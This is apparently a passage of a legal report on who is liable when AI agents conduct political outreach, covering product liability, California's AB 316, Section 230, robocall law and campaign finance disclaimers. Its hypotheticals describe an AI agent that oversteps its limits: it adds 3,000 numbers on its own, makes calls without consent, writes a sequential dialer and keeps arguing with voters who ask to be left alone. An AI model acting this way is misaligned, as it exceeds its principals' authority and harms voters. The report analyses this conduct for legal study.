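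Free speech is a more serious objection in politics. Ayres and Balkin argue that requiring proof of a guilty mind protects people from being scared out of speaking, and that software cannot be scared. They are right about software, but the campaign using it can be scared. If the campaign had to pay for every careless error its software made about an opponent, it might restrict the software to bland remarks, and the Supreme Court adopted the actual malice rule to prevent that sort of caution. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' rights to receive speech would not justify a subjective standard either, but this does not address a campaign using software to express its own views. The objection is much weaker against liability for wrong election dates, because requiring a campaign to check dates does not inhibit political debate.

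### When the model or service is a defective product

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer without showing that a particular employee was careless. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. Courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness and asking whether a safer alternative was feasible.

American courts have been reluctant to extend product liability to information. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. A false election date in a text message looks similar, because the harm would also come from relying on information.

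Garcia v. Character Technologies offered a way around that obstacle. Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one of the app's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app, but not for claims that arose from ideas or expressions within it. She also let claims against Google proceed, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component and helped integrate it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) drew two lessons for AI companies from the 2025 court rulings and called design liability the more immediate and consequential one.

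A ruling at that stage only decides whether a claim could succeed if the plaintiff's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury found Character Technologies or Google liable, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. The misled voter could still follow this case in framing her claim, focusing less on the false sentence than on the decision to let a language model compose election dates when the service could have copied them.

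The claim is stronger against the vendor than against the developer. All general-purpose models make factual errors, and developers warn users about them. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had given a journalist a false report that he was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users about errors and partly because Walters had not proved that it was careless. A voter texting with a candidate's "virtual assistant" may never see such a warning.

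European law is clearer about software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and allows claims against the makers of components. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for losing the chance to vote.

### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. Defendants may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

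Krell called the law "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's announcement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Lawmakers were mostly acting in advance. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments*, says that nobody had tested the autonomy defence in court, although the law firm Baker Botts says some AI developers had tried to assert it. A University of San Diego (2025) letter urging the governor to sign compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog. AB 316 is less strict than California's dog-bite law, which makes owners pay even when they have been careful. Under AB 316, the plaintiff must still prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong.

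TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, complained that the bill risked creating strict liability by shutting out arguments about foreseeability and user error. The final text largely addresses this complaint by preserving both kinds of evidence. According to the Legislature's analysis, the bill is meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system "acted unforeseeably", but it is unclear how it can do so when the statute expressly lets them present evidence about foreseeability.

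A campaign cannot defend itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to add 3,000 numbers, but it can presumably argue that no reasonable operator would have expected a texting agent to do so. Since both defenses describe the same event, any competent lawyer will use the second. Courts could keep the two separate by requiring evidence of what the operator knew, such as test results, the vendor's warnings and reports of earlier incidents, and by giving no weight to the fact alone that nobody ordered the act.

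It is also unclear who counts as having "used" the agent. The vendor and the operator used the agent, and a campaign that hired them probably did too. A candidate who merely benefited from an outside group's texts, as Chris Taylor did in Wisconsin, probably did not. No published decision appears to apply the section.

Utah passed a narrower rule in 2024 that prevents a business from defending itself against claims under the state's consumer protection statutes by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. Texas instead made liability under its own AI law depend largely on intent, a contrast that Baker Botts also draws.

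Congress could override laws like AB 316 but had not done so by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which federal rules would displace conflicting state AI laws, but neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute.

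The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would leave in place generally applicable law and rules for deployers and users, so AB 316 would probably survive. Broader wording could hurt the voter's case much more. According to a 2025 critique of an earlier proposal, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the Supreme Court counts common-law and product liability claims as "regulating". A law that barred states from regulating AI might therefore block even an ordinary negligence suit.

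### Political speech and Section 230

The First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and a false statement doesn't lose all protection just because it is false. But in Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. That remark supports laws against deceiving voters, but it is less help to someone suing over an honest mistake, because it refers to intent.

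The judge in Garcia said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. A campaign has a better argument than Character Technologies did that its agent's output is speech, because the agent is delivering a candidate's message. But the campaign must then accept the text as its own speech, which makes it awkward to claim in the same case that the software alone was responsible.

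Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 may also protect developers and vendors. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It does not cover content that the service helped create, even in part. Many lawyers doubt that it covers a language model's answers, because the model generates them, but no appeals court has settled the question.

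Liability could depend largely on where the error came from. If the campaign's briefing notes contained the wrong date and the agent repeated it, the vendor could plausibly argue that someone else provided the information. That defence looks weak if the notes were right and the model changed the date. A developer would also find it hard to argue both that the answer was its own protected speech and that it came from someone else.

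### Developers' rules on campaigning

The three developers whose models support most AI agents differ on whether customers may use those models for campaigns. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic dropped its blanket ban on campaign content in September 2025, but kept bans on deceiving voters, disrupting democratic processes and targeting voters. Google's policy of December 2024 has no general ban on campaigning, but forbids users from making misleading claims about democratic processes in order to deceive.

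As written, OpenAI's terms would prohibit the California agent altogether, unless OpenAI had agreed to an exception. Anthropic's would probably prohibit it for targeting undecided voters. Google's might allow it, since nobody meant to deceive anyone about the date. Developers revise these terms often, so a court would look at the version in force when the messages went out.

A ban in the developer's contract with the customer does not by itself move liability to the customer, because the contract can't take away the claim of a voter who never signed it. If the customer violates the ban, the developer may be able to close the account. An indemnity clause may also require the customer to reimburse the developer for damages, but the developer can recover only what the customer is able to pay.

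The ban can be evidence for either side. A developer that looks for forbidden campaigning and closes the accounts it finds can cite the ban as part of its reasonable care. If the developer never enforces the ban, the voter's lawyer can use it to show that the developer foresaw the risk. Ayres and Balkin would hold designers responsible for foreseeable misuse, and say that a warning does not excuse careless design.

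Bans may also push the work towards weaker companies. Kolt notes a similar risk in holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones. A higher standard for campaign products could lead large developers to leave them to smaller firms with less money for testing and damages, though it seems fair to expect these products to be more accurate about elections.

### Who would pay for the wrong date

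The voter's biggest problem is showing a loss that the law recognises. Negligence and product liability mainly protect people's bodies and property, and claims over careless misinformation usually require a financial loss, which Moffatt had. American courts have long allowed damages against officials who wrongly turn a voter away, but a private campaign that gives a wrong date by mistake is a different kind of defendant. A judge might well dismiss the case for lack of a recognised loss before considering the role of AI. AB 316 would not help the voter, because it removes a defence and does not create a new claim.

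Causation would also be hard to prove. A voter who was given too early a date may have lost nothing. California mails a ballot to every active registered voter, so the defendants would argue that she had the correct date at home. Under the state's comparative fault rule, her own carelessness would reduce her damages but not eliminate them.

If a court did accept the loss, the vendor would be the most exposed to liability, because it sold the service for use in elections and could have fixed the date in the software. The campaign would come next, because the message was its own statement and it could have checked the answers. If the campaign had supplied the wrong date, it would be more exposed than the vendor. The developer would be the hardest to hold liable, unless it knew of a specific weakness with dates and did not disclose it.

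In the variant with no campaign, the private individual who ran the agent has clearly "used" it within the meaning of AB 316, and may have no vendor to share the liability. The voter would first have to identify that person, and any recovery would then depend on whether the person could pay.

Even a winnable case might never reach court. Each of the 400 voters would have to prove that she relied on the message and suffered a loss, and few lawyers would think the sum worth pursuing. People who received the 3,000 unwanted calls are in a better position, because federal robocall law sets a fixed sum per call and requires no proof of financial loss.

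## Robocall and text message law

Congress wrote the federal robocall law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), for machines that dialled thousands of numbers and played a recorded message. Its central rule still suits AI callers better than most general liability law does, because a caller can break it without meaning to.

The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* prohibits calls to mobile phones that use an autodialer or "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has given prior express consent. Emergency calls are exempt. In part (a) of the California example, the 3,000 AI-voiced calls made without consent look like 3,000 violations.

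### The four parts of the test

Campaigns have looked for ways to reach voters that don't legally count as calls. In 2021 the committee Perdue for Senate asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the detailed rules under the TCPA, to exclude ringless voicemail. This puts a recording in someone's mailbox without ringing the phone. According to the law firm Mintz (2021), the committee argued that ringless voicemail was not a "call" and annoyed people less than a call does. The next year, in another company's case, the FCC ruled that ringless voicemail was a call. An AI agent that switched to ringless voicemail to avoid disturbing people would therefore still need their consent.

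In February 2024, a few weeks after the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire, the FCC unanimously ruled that the restrictions on calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover current AI technologies that generate human voices (*Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, 2024). As Inside Global Tech (2024) notes, the restrictions apply even when a live person on the line is controlling the voice, so a campaign can't avoid them by having a volunteer supervise the AI.

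Callers had already tried something similar with soundboards, which let a worker respond to people by playing snippets of recorded speech. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Yodel Petition Comments*, a federal court found that the company Yodel had broken the TCPA by making tens of millions of such telemarketing calls without consent.

Elias Law Group's *The FCC Did Not Ban All AI Robocalls* explains that the FCC's 2024 ruling put AI robocalls under the same rules as other robocalls, though some headlines reported it as a ban. A campaign may use an AI voice to call mobile phones whose owners have consented. It may also call home landlines without consent, as long as it makes no more than three calls to a line in 30 days and lets people opt out.

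The type of phone, the third part of the test, is therefore very important for political callers. After the 2024 ruling, the advocacy group Public Citizen warned in *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can’t Solve the Larger Problem* that the ban on artificial voices generally does not apply to noncommercial calls. That is true for landlines, but the FCC said in a 2015 order that the consent requirement applies to calls to mobile phones whatever they are about.

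An agent that finds its own numbers has to check what kind of line each one is. The FCC rules make few exceptions for mistakes. *Delivery restrictions*, in the government's online edition of the rules (eCFR), gives a caller a 15-day grace period after someone moves a landline number to a mobile phone, but only if the caller did not know it was calling a mobile.

Consent is the requirement an autonomous agent is most likely to get wrong, because it can have someone's number without having permission to call it. Under the 2015 order, the caller must prove consent, and a number's presence in another person's contact list does not show it. The FCC said in 1992 that people who knowingly release their numbers have in effect given permission to be called, and a campaign might use this to defend calls to numbers from voter registration forms. But that argument is weakened by the fact that those voters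 gave their numbers to an election office, and it is weaker still for numbers that an agent bought from a data broker or found online.

An intermediary can pass on a person's consent, but only if that person gave it. The FCC applied this rule to GroupMe, a group texting service that relied on each group's organiser to get the members' permission. If the organiser had not done so, GroupMe remained liable. An AI vendor is in much the same position if its contract requires the campaign to promise that everyone has consented. The promise may let the vendor recover money from the campaign, but it is no defence to a claim by a voter who did not consent.

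People can also withdraw consent by any reasonable method, and the caller must comply within ten business days. A text reply counts if a reasonable person would understand it as a request to stop, even without the word "stop". Language models may well be better at recognising such replies than older software that searched for keywords. But the agent must also remove the number from its list, and an agent whose goal is to win over reluctant voters might instead respond to "please leave me alone" with another argument.

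### What 3,000 calls would cost

A person who receives an illegal call can sue for actual financial loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. If the defendant broke the law "willfully or knowingly", the court may award up to three times as much. At $500 per violation, one call to each of the 3,000 numbers would total $1.5 million, or up to $4.5 million if the court tripled the award. A second round of calls would double both figures.

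The TCPA's basic award of $500 does not depend on whether anyone foresaw what the agent would do. California's AB 316 still lets defendants argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but that argument does not defeat a claim for that award.

The agent's autonomy could still affect whether the campaign owes the higher award. Courts disagree about whether "knowingly" means knowing that one is making the call or knowing that the call is illegal. On either reading, a campaign that did not know its agent was collecting numbers has a fair argument for paying $500 per call instead of $1,500. It loses that argument once it finds out. If the agent made 500 calls on the first day, and the campaign let the other 2,500 go ahead after a staff member saw the new numbers in the log, it could owe $250,000 for the first day and $3.75 million for the rest.

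This gives a campaign a reason not to look at its own logs. A court could weaken that incentive by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, especially if the vendor's software showed the growing list to anyone who logged in.

Few people would hire a lawyer over $500, but the calls are nearly identical and the agent's log lists all of them, which makes the case suitable for a class action. In Wakefield v. ViSalus, a jury found that a marketing company had made about 1.85 million illegal calls, which led to a judgment of $925 million. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, told the trial judge to consider whether so large a sum was unconstitutional. An award of $1.5 million for 3,000 calls is much less likely to raise that problem, but many congressional campaigns could not pay it.

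The FCC can also impose fines, and a state attorney general can sue on behalf of residents over a pattern of illegal calls. These powers matter most when the caller is a private individual with little money, as in part (c) of the example. That person would owe the same damages as the campaign, but a class action lawyer would have little reason to take the case.

### Who "makes" the call

The ban applies to "any person" who makes an illegal call. Software is not a person in this sense, so a court has to decide which of the people and companies behind an agent made its calls. Most of the FCC's answers to that question come from disputes over telemarketers and phone apps.

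The first important ruling, in 2013, concerned the satellite television company Dish Network, whose independent retailers had made illegal sales calls. The FCC said that the initiator of a call is whoever takes the steps needed to physically place it, and that a company does not initiate a call just because the call promotes its products. But a seller can be vicariously liable for callers who act on its behalf, under the ordinary rules of authority, apparent authority and ratification.

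The ruling was about sellers, which political campaigns are not, but courts have not confined vicarious liability to sales. In Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez, the US Navy hired an advertising agency for a recruitment campaign, and the agency used a subcontractor to send the texts. The Ninth Circuit held that the agency could be liable for texts the subcontractor sent to people who had not consented. The Supreme Court said in 2016 that it had no reason to question this kind of liability.

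A campaign that hires an AI vendor is in a similar position. The vendor is a company, so it can be a legal agent even though its software can't. If the vendor made the 3,000 calls, the recipients could try to hold the campaign liable by showing that the campaign's instructions authorised the calls, or that the campaign learned of them and carried on.

#### When the caller is a platform

In July 2015, the FCC considered whether a vendor had made the calls. The order, summarised in the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2015), dealt with apps that sent texts for their users. According to National Law Review, the FCC looked at all the circumstances to decide who took the steps needed to physically place the call, and whether anyone else was involved enough to count as having initiated it too. In three of the cases, the answer depended mainly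 on who had made the choices.

| App | Who decided to send the text | Who chose the recipients | Who chose the words | Who initiated it, according to the FCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouMail (automatic text replies to people who leave a voicemail) | The user | The user, by turning on replies to callers | The user | The user |
| TextMe (invitations to join the app) | The user | The user | TextMe | The user |
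| Glide (invitations sent automatically to a user's whole contact list) | Glide | Glide | Glide | Glide |

The TextMe decision is the closest of the three. The company wrote the invitations and its own computers sent them, but users had to press a button to invite friends, choose some or all of them, and then press another button to send. The FCC concluded that these choices "effectively program the cloud-based dialer" and that the user therefore placed the call. In the Glide case, the user had "no discernible role" in any of the decisions.

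This applies fairly easily to a reply-only agent. The campaign supplies the list and approves the opening message, so it resembles a TextMe user, even if the vendor's system sends the messages. The model writes the replies, but the TextMe decision suggests that writing the words is not enough to make someone the initiator. This favors developers, because even a developer whose model composed every sentence of every call would have only what the FCC calls "some role, however minor, in the causal chain".

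The California agent looks more like Glide. Nobody at the campaign chose the 3,000 people or decided to call them. The vendor's system did both, and the vendor had given the agent the ability to add numbers. The vendor could reply that the campaign set the goal and started the agent, as a TextMe user starts the invitations. But a TextMe user who selects "all friends" knows which list they are choosing, whereas someone still has to find the "undecided voters". On these facts, the vendor probably initiated the calls, and the campaign might be liable for the vendor's conduct.

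The timing of the calls matters less. Even a 1991 autodialer determined the exact second each phone rang, and nobody thought this relieved its owner of responsibility. A campaign that lets an agent call at any time during the two weeks before an election has made the important decision about timing.

Kolt's worry that a campaign could reduce its liability by supervising less also applies here, because a campaign that makes fewer choices looks less like the initiator. But under the 2015 test, the liability it avoids tends to fall on the vendor. That gives vendors a reason to make their clients approve every list, which would be a useful safeguard if the clients read the lists.

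The private individual in part (c) has no vendor to blame. If they ran the agent on their own computer and gave it a phone line, only they took any steps towards placing the calls. The FCC's treatment of GTL, which handles collect calls from prisoners, gives some reason to reject the defence that they never told the agent to call anyone. The FCC said the prisoner made the original call, but it treated the automated follow-up calls about billing as GTL's own. Those calls needed consent or an exemption, even though the prisoner's call had triggered them.

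#### A vendor's knowledge

The law firm K&L Gates lists further factors that could make a platform liable under the 2015 order, including wilfully helping callers to fake their phone numbers and knowingly letting clients use the platform for unlawful purposes. The second factor is the most likely to apply to a developer. If a developer's monitoring showed that a customer was making illegal AI calls and the developer left the account open, a recipient could argue that the developer had become more than a minor participant. That argument would be hard to sustain if the developer supplied only text and another company provided the voice and phone line.

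In 2009 the texting company Club Texting asked the FCC to hold it to the more lenient standard for fax broadcasters, which send faxes for paying clients. A fax broadcaster is liable for unlawful advertisements only if it was highly involved in the unlawful activity or had actual notice of it, and failed to take steps to prevent it. In Compliance Magazine's *Commission Denies Petition for TCPA Exemption for “Robo-Texting”* reports that the FCC refused in January 2016 and kept its 2015 test for text platforms. An AI vendor therefore can't rely on showing that it had no notice of what its agent was doing. The fax standard probably wouldn't have protected a vendor whose own software found the numbers anyway, since choosing the recipients is a high degree of involvement.

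#### Saying who is responsible

Every call with a recorded or artificial voice must begin by clearly identifying the business, person or other entity "responsible for initiating the call". The message must also give that entity's phone number. These duties apply even if the person called has consented.

Ashley's greeting in 2023 named the Daniels campaign, since "Ashley" alone would identify nobody. The choice of name is less obvious in the California case because, if the vendor initiated the calls, the rule read literally requires the agent to name a company that voters have never heard of. For exempt calls to landlines, the FCC's rules separately require the name of the person or entity on whose behalf the caller is acting. The sensible course is to name both the vendor and the campaign in every call, with a fixed opening so that the model can't omit either.

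A recipient may be unable to sue for damages when a caller omits its name, because courts have often treated the identification duty as part of the technical standards, which private parties cannot sue to enforce. The FCC and the states can still enforce the duty. An operator who wants to stay hidden will ignore it, so it helps voters most when the caller is already fairly honest.

### Why texts are different

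If the California agent had texted the same 3,000 people instead of calling them, the campaign and vendor would probably owe nothing under the TCPA. The FCC has long treated a text as a call, so the first part of the test is met. But the Ninth Circuit held in Trim v. Reward Zone USA (2023) that ordinary text messages do not use a "prerecorded voice", because "voice" refers to sound. The FCC's 2024 ruling did not change this. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) stressed that the ruling does not require consent for using AI to write text.

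The statute defines an autodialer as equipment that has the "capacity" to dial phone numbers and to store or produce them with "a random or sequential number generator". For years, some courts read this to include any system that automatically dialled numbers from a stored list, which would have covered nearly all campaign texting where a person did not send each message.

The Supreme Court rejected that reading in Facebook v. Duguid (2021). Noah Duguid had no Facebook account but received texts warning him that someone had logged in to one. Facebook had sent the warnings to a stored number linked to that account. The Court held that equipment is an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce phone numbers. It reasoned that a broader definition could cover any ordinary smartphone.

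A footnote in the decision mentioned a device that used a random number generator to decide the order in which to call numbers on an existing list. Plaintiffs argued that many texting systems do this and so are still autodialers. The Ninth Circuit rejected their argument in Borden v. eFinancial (2022), holding that the generator must produce the phone numbers themselves. Borden binds federal trial courts in California.

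An AI agent that looks for undecided voters picks each number because of what it has inferred about the owner, which is almost the opposite of random dialling. The more carefully it chooses its targets, the further it moves from the legal definition of an autodialer. Congress was worried about machines that tied up emergency lines and hospital switchboards by dialling blindly, and an agent that chooses its targets carefully doesn't do that. But people also object to strangers contacting them without permission, and careful targeting doesn't address that objection.

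An agent could still become an autodialer. If it were told to reach more voters and could not find their numbers, it might write a short program that tries every number in a local area code in order, which is clearly sequential generation. It is less clear whether the mere ability to write such a program gives the agent's equipment the required "capacity". The FCC interpreted capacity broadly in 2015, over the dissent of Commissioner Ajit Pai, who said the order "dramatically expands the TCPA's reach". A federal appeals court set aside that part of the order in 2018, partly because it could have covered every smartphone. A court would probably look for evidence that the agent had actually generated numbers this way.

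The FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide* still tells voters that campaigns may not send autodialed texts to mobile phones without consent. This is accurate but misleading, because few texting systems now count as autodialers. The national do-not-call list offers voters little help either, since it covers attempts to sell goods, services or investments, not messages asking for a vote.

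The legal difference between calls and texts may partly explain why the AI outreach that reporters described in 2026 was mostly by text. Another reason may be that many people refuse to answer calls from unknown numbers. The legal difference has little to do with harm, since a text with the wrong election date misleads a voter as effectively as a call does, and the voter can forward it to friends.

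### Courts no longer have to follow the FCC

Much of the law described so far consists of FCC interpretations, which lost some of their authority in June 2025. In McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson, a dispute over unwanted faxes, a lower court had treated an FCC interpretation of the TCPA as binding. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that trial courts in such lawsuits must decide for themselves what the statute means. They should give the agency's view appropriate respect but don't have to adopt it.

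The ruling on AI voices is likely to survive this, although a defendant could argue that an AI that listens and answers is more like a live caller than the machines Congress had in mind in 1991. The statute lists "artificial" voices as well as "prerecorded" ones, so "artificial" must cover something other than a recording, and a computer-generated voice is the obvious candidate. Vicarious liability also looks secure, because it rests on general agency principles that courts apply without relying on the FCC.

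The 2015 test for platforms is more vulnerable. The statute prohibits anyone from "making" an illegal call to a mobile phone, and a judge might find that the FCC's questions about who chose the recipients and the words have little basis in that word. A judge who looked only at whose equipment dialled would hold the vendor liable even if the campaign had supplied the list. Another might say that whoever started the agent made all its calls. No court appears to have decided who makes an AI agent's calls, so vendors and campaigns can't be sure how they would share liability.

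McLaughlin also reopened the question of whether a text is a "call". In Jones v. Blackstone Medical Services (2025), a federal judge in Illinois held that text messages are not "telephone calls" under the part of the TCPA that lets people sue over do-not-call violations. A judge in Florida agreed a few weeks later in Davis v. CVS Pharmacy. A judge in Oregon reached the opposite conclusion in Wilson v. Skopos Financial, also in 2025, reasoning that a text invades a person's privacy much as a call does.

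Those three cases concerned commercial texts, and the do-not-call provision is worded differently from the ban on calls to mobile phones. California's federal courts have firmer guidance on the ban, because the Ninth Circuit held in 2009 that a text is a call. In Howard v. Republican National Committee (2026), it again treated a text as a call, but it rejected a claim based on the recorded voice in a video that the party had attached. The dispute has limited effect on campaigns, because most of their texts already fall outside the ban under Duguid. A ruling that texts are not calls would also exempt the rare texts that an agent sends to randomly generated numbers.

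### Two petitions to change the rules

On 4 September 2026, two months before the midterm elections, the FCC asked for public comments on two requests in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). One would exempt AI-voiced political calls from the consent requirement, and the other would apply it to much more texting.

#### Club for Growth and AI voices

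The first request came from Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy. It asked the FCC to let callers use an artificial or recorded voice, including an AI-generated voice, for noncommercial political calls to mobile phones without prior consent. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the change would apply to callers generally, not just to Club for Growth.

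Club for Growth proposed the conditions that already apply to landlines. A caller could call a line no more than three times in 30 days and would have to provide an automated opt-out and keep its own do-not-call list. The calls would also have to be free for the recipient.

The group argued that the present rules "chill important political speech". *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that it wanted to reach voters in more languages and said the change would make polls more accurate. Its complaint about consistency has some merit, because a campaign may use an AI voice to call a retired voter's landline without consent but needs consent to call the mobile phone of a younger voter who has no landline. The group also pointed out that the FCC lets parcel companies and banks make certain automated calls to mobile phones without consent, and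 said political speech deserves the same treatment.

However, the comparison with parcel companies and banks is weak. A parcel company may send one notice per package, plus a limited number of extra notices if it needs a signature. A bank may call only a number that its customer provided, and only about matters such as suspected fraud. Both messages must be short and free of advertising. In each case the recipient already deals with the caller and probably wants the information. A voter whose number an AI agent found in a database has no such relationship with the campaign.

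In Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants (2020), political consultants who wanted to make robocalls to mobile phones challenged the ban on such calls on free speech grounds, because it exempted calls to collect government debts. The Supreme Court agreed that the exemption unfairly favoured one kind of speech, but it struck out only the exemption and left the ban in place, so the consultants still could not make their calls. If a court found that the parcel and bank exemptions unfairly disadvantage political callers, it might likewise remove those exemptions and keep the ban.

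Opponents warned mainly about call volume and deception. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, told Swenson that the change would create "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that it would weaken a major deterrent to abuse just before an election. He also worried that voters would not know what an AI agent on the phone was doing with their data. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, said that an AI in a live conversation could make false promises about a candidate or give incomplete information.

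The limit of three calls is less protective than it sounds. *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, points out that the limit applies to each caller separately. A voter in a close race may hear from many campaigns, committees and non-profit groups. If 20 of them used their full allowance, the voter would get 60 calls in 30 days. Rouzer adds that a caller could take ten days to honour a request to stop, by which time the election might be over.

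The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that there is no workable definition of a "political call". This is also a legal problem, because the TCPA requires any exemption for such calls to specify which classes of parties may call, which classes they may call, and how many calls they may make. AI agents make a definition harder to apply, because a conversation might begin as a poll, turn into an appeal for a candidate and end with an offer of campaign merchandise without anyone planning it.

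In the California example, if the exemption had been in force and the agent had followed its conditions, the lack of consent would no longer make the 3,000 calls illegal under the TCPA, and the potential bill of $1.5 million would drop to zero. The campaign would still have to identify itself and let people opt out. State law could still prohibit the calls, because the TCPA allows states to impose stricter rules on automated calls within their borders.

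Replies to the public comments were due on 19 October, and Swenson reported that the FCC could rule later that month. EPIC published an account of its opposition on 30 October, four days before the election, and no FCC decision was known by then. Approval after the election would affect only later campaigns, not those of 2026.

#### Joe Shields and the "send" button

Joe Shields filed the second petition in May 2026. It concerns peer-to-peer texting, in which a person presses a button to send each message from a prepared list. Shields asked the FCC to declare such a system an autodialer if it uses "a perfunctory human being" whose only job is to click "send" on thousands of texts an hour.

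Campaigns adopted peer-to-peer texting partly because having a person click "send" seemed to exempt their texts from autodialer restrictions. In 2020 the FCC ruled that a texting platform is not an autodialer if a person must actively send each message. This history may help explain why, as Eric Wilson observed, a human almost always sends the first text.

The best argument for Shields is that clicking send often involves no judgement. Someone who sends 3,600 texts an hour has one second for each, which is not enough time to consider whether the recipient has consented or the message is accurate. Treating this person as the sender protects the campaign but not the voter. The same is largely true of a staff member who approves an AI agent's messages in bulk.

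The main obstacle is Duguid, in which the Supreme Court defined an autodialer by how it generates numbers. A system that works through a chosen list falls outside that definition, regardless of whether a person clicks or how attentively they do so. Congress could change the definition, but the statute still uses the one from 1991. JD Supra's *TCPA FCC Petitions Tracker June 2018* (2018) describes a bill that would have covered automated calls to numbers on a list unless the caller could show that placing them required substantial further human involvement.

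Another practical objection is that a broad ruling could expose campaigns that use peer-to-peer texting, which lets volunteers contact many voters cheaply, to $500 in damages for each text sent by a volunteer who clicked too quickly. Courts would have to decide how much thought a volunteer must give each click, and few campaigns could prove how attentive their volunteers had been.

Shields wants the FCC to interpret a definition. Under McLaughlin, trial courts could reject that interpretation, and after Duguid they probably would. Club for Growth wants an exemption, which courts would have less room to disregard because the TCPA expressly allows the FCC to grant it. If the FCC approved both petitions, AI-voiced political calls would probably become legal in practice, and most AI-written texts would remain outside the TCPA.

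## Campaign finance law and the duty to say who paid

Federal campaign finance law is mostly about who paid for a message, whereas liability under robocall law depends on who made the call. When an AI agent did the talking, it is often easier to establish who paid. The Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 limits contributions to candidates, requires people to report much of their political spending, and requires many political messages to carry a disclaimer, which is a notice of who paid for the message and whether a candidate authorised it. The six-seat Federal Election Commission (FEC) writes the detailed rules and enforces them in civil cases.

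The rules cover elections for Congress and the presidency, so they apply to the campaign in the California example but not to the texts that Defend Our Courts sent about a state judge. They also do little to require accuracy. A text that gives the wrong election date complies with the disclaimer rule if it correctly names the committee that paid.

### Spenders, authors and agents

The duties fall on a "person", which the eCFR's *Scope and Definitions* defines as an individual, partnership, committee, association, corporation, labour organisation, or any other organisation or group of persons. An AI system is none of these. An "expenditure" is a payment, gift or other transfer of money or "anything of value" that a person makes to influence a federal election. When an AI agent triggers a payment with a card, the cardholder is the person who makes it.

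The word "agent" has a narrower meaning in campaign finance law than in the software business. The FEC's rules on coordination between campaigns and outside spenders, in the text published by FindLaw, define an agent as "any person who has actual authority, either express or implied", to do things such as requesting a message on a candidate's behalf. A campaign manager or a vendor can be an agent under this definition, but software can't, as is also the case in general agency law.

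Writing a message creates few duties by itself. The FEC's rule on paid online advertising, set out in the eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, puts the disclaimer duty on whoever pays to place the advertisement, "regardless of whether that person originally created, produced, or distributed the communication". A campaign that pays to place an advertisement therefore has the same disclaimer duty even if a language model wrote it, and the model's developer has no such duty merely because its model wrote the words.

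The definition of an expenditure leaves a gap for agents that depart from their instructions. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to promote the shop, and the agent spends $400 on calls urging people to vote against a congresswoman who opposes a nearby development. The owner paid for the calls, but not to influence an election, and the software's goal does not count as a person's purpose. The calls probably become the owner's expenditure only if the owner finds out and lets them continue.

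### Which messages need a disclaimer

Most of the disclaimer rule applies to "public communications", which include broadcasts, newspaper advertisements, mass mailings, telephone banks and other general public political advertising. Online messages count only if someone pays to place or promote them on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform. Political committees, which include every candidate's official campaign organisation, have some extra duties.

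| Message | From a political committee | From anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 "substantially similar" phone calls within 30 days | Disclaimer needed | Needed if the calls expressly urge a vote for or against a candidate, or ask for contributions |
| Emails | Needed for more than 500 that are "substantially similar" | Not needed |
| A website or app open to the public | Needed | Not needed |
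| Paid advertisement on someone else's website or app | Needed | Needed if it urges a vote or asks for contributions |
| Text messages | Unsettled | Unsettled |

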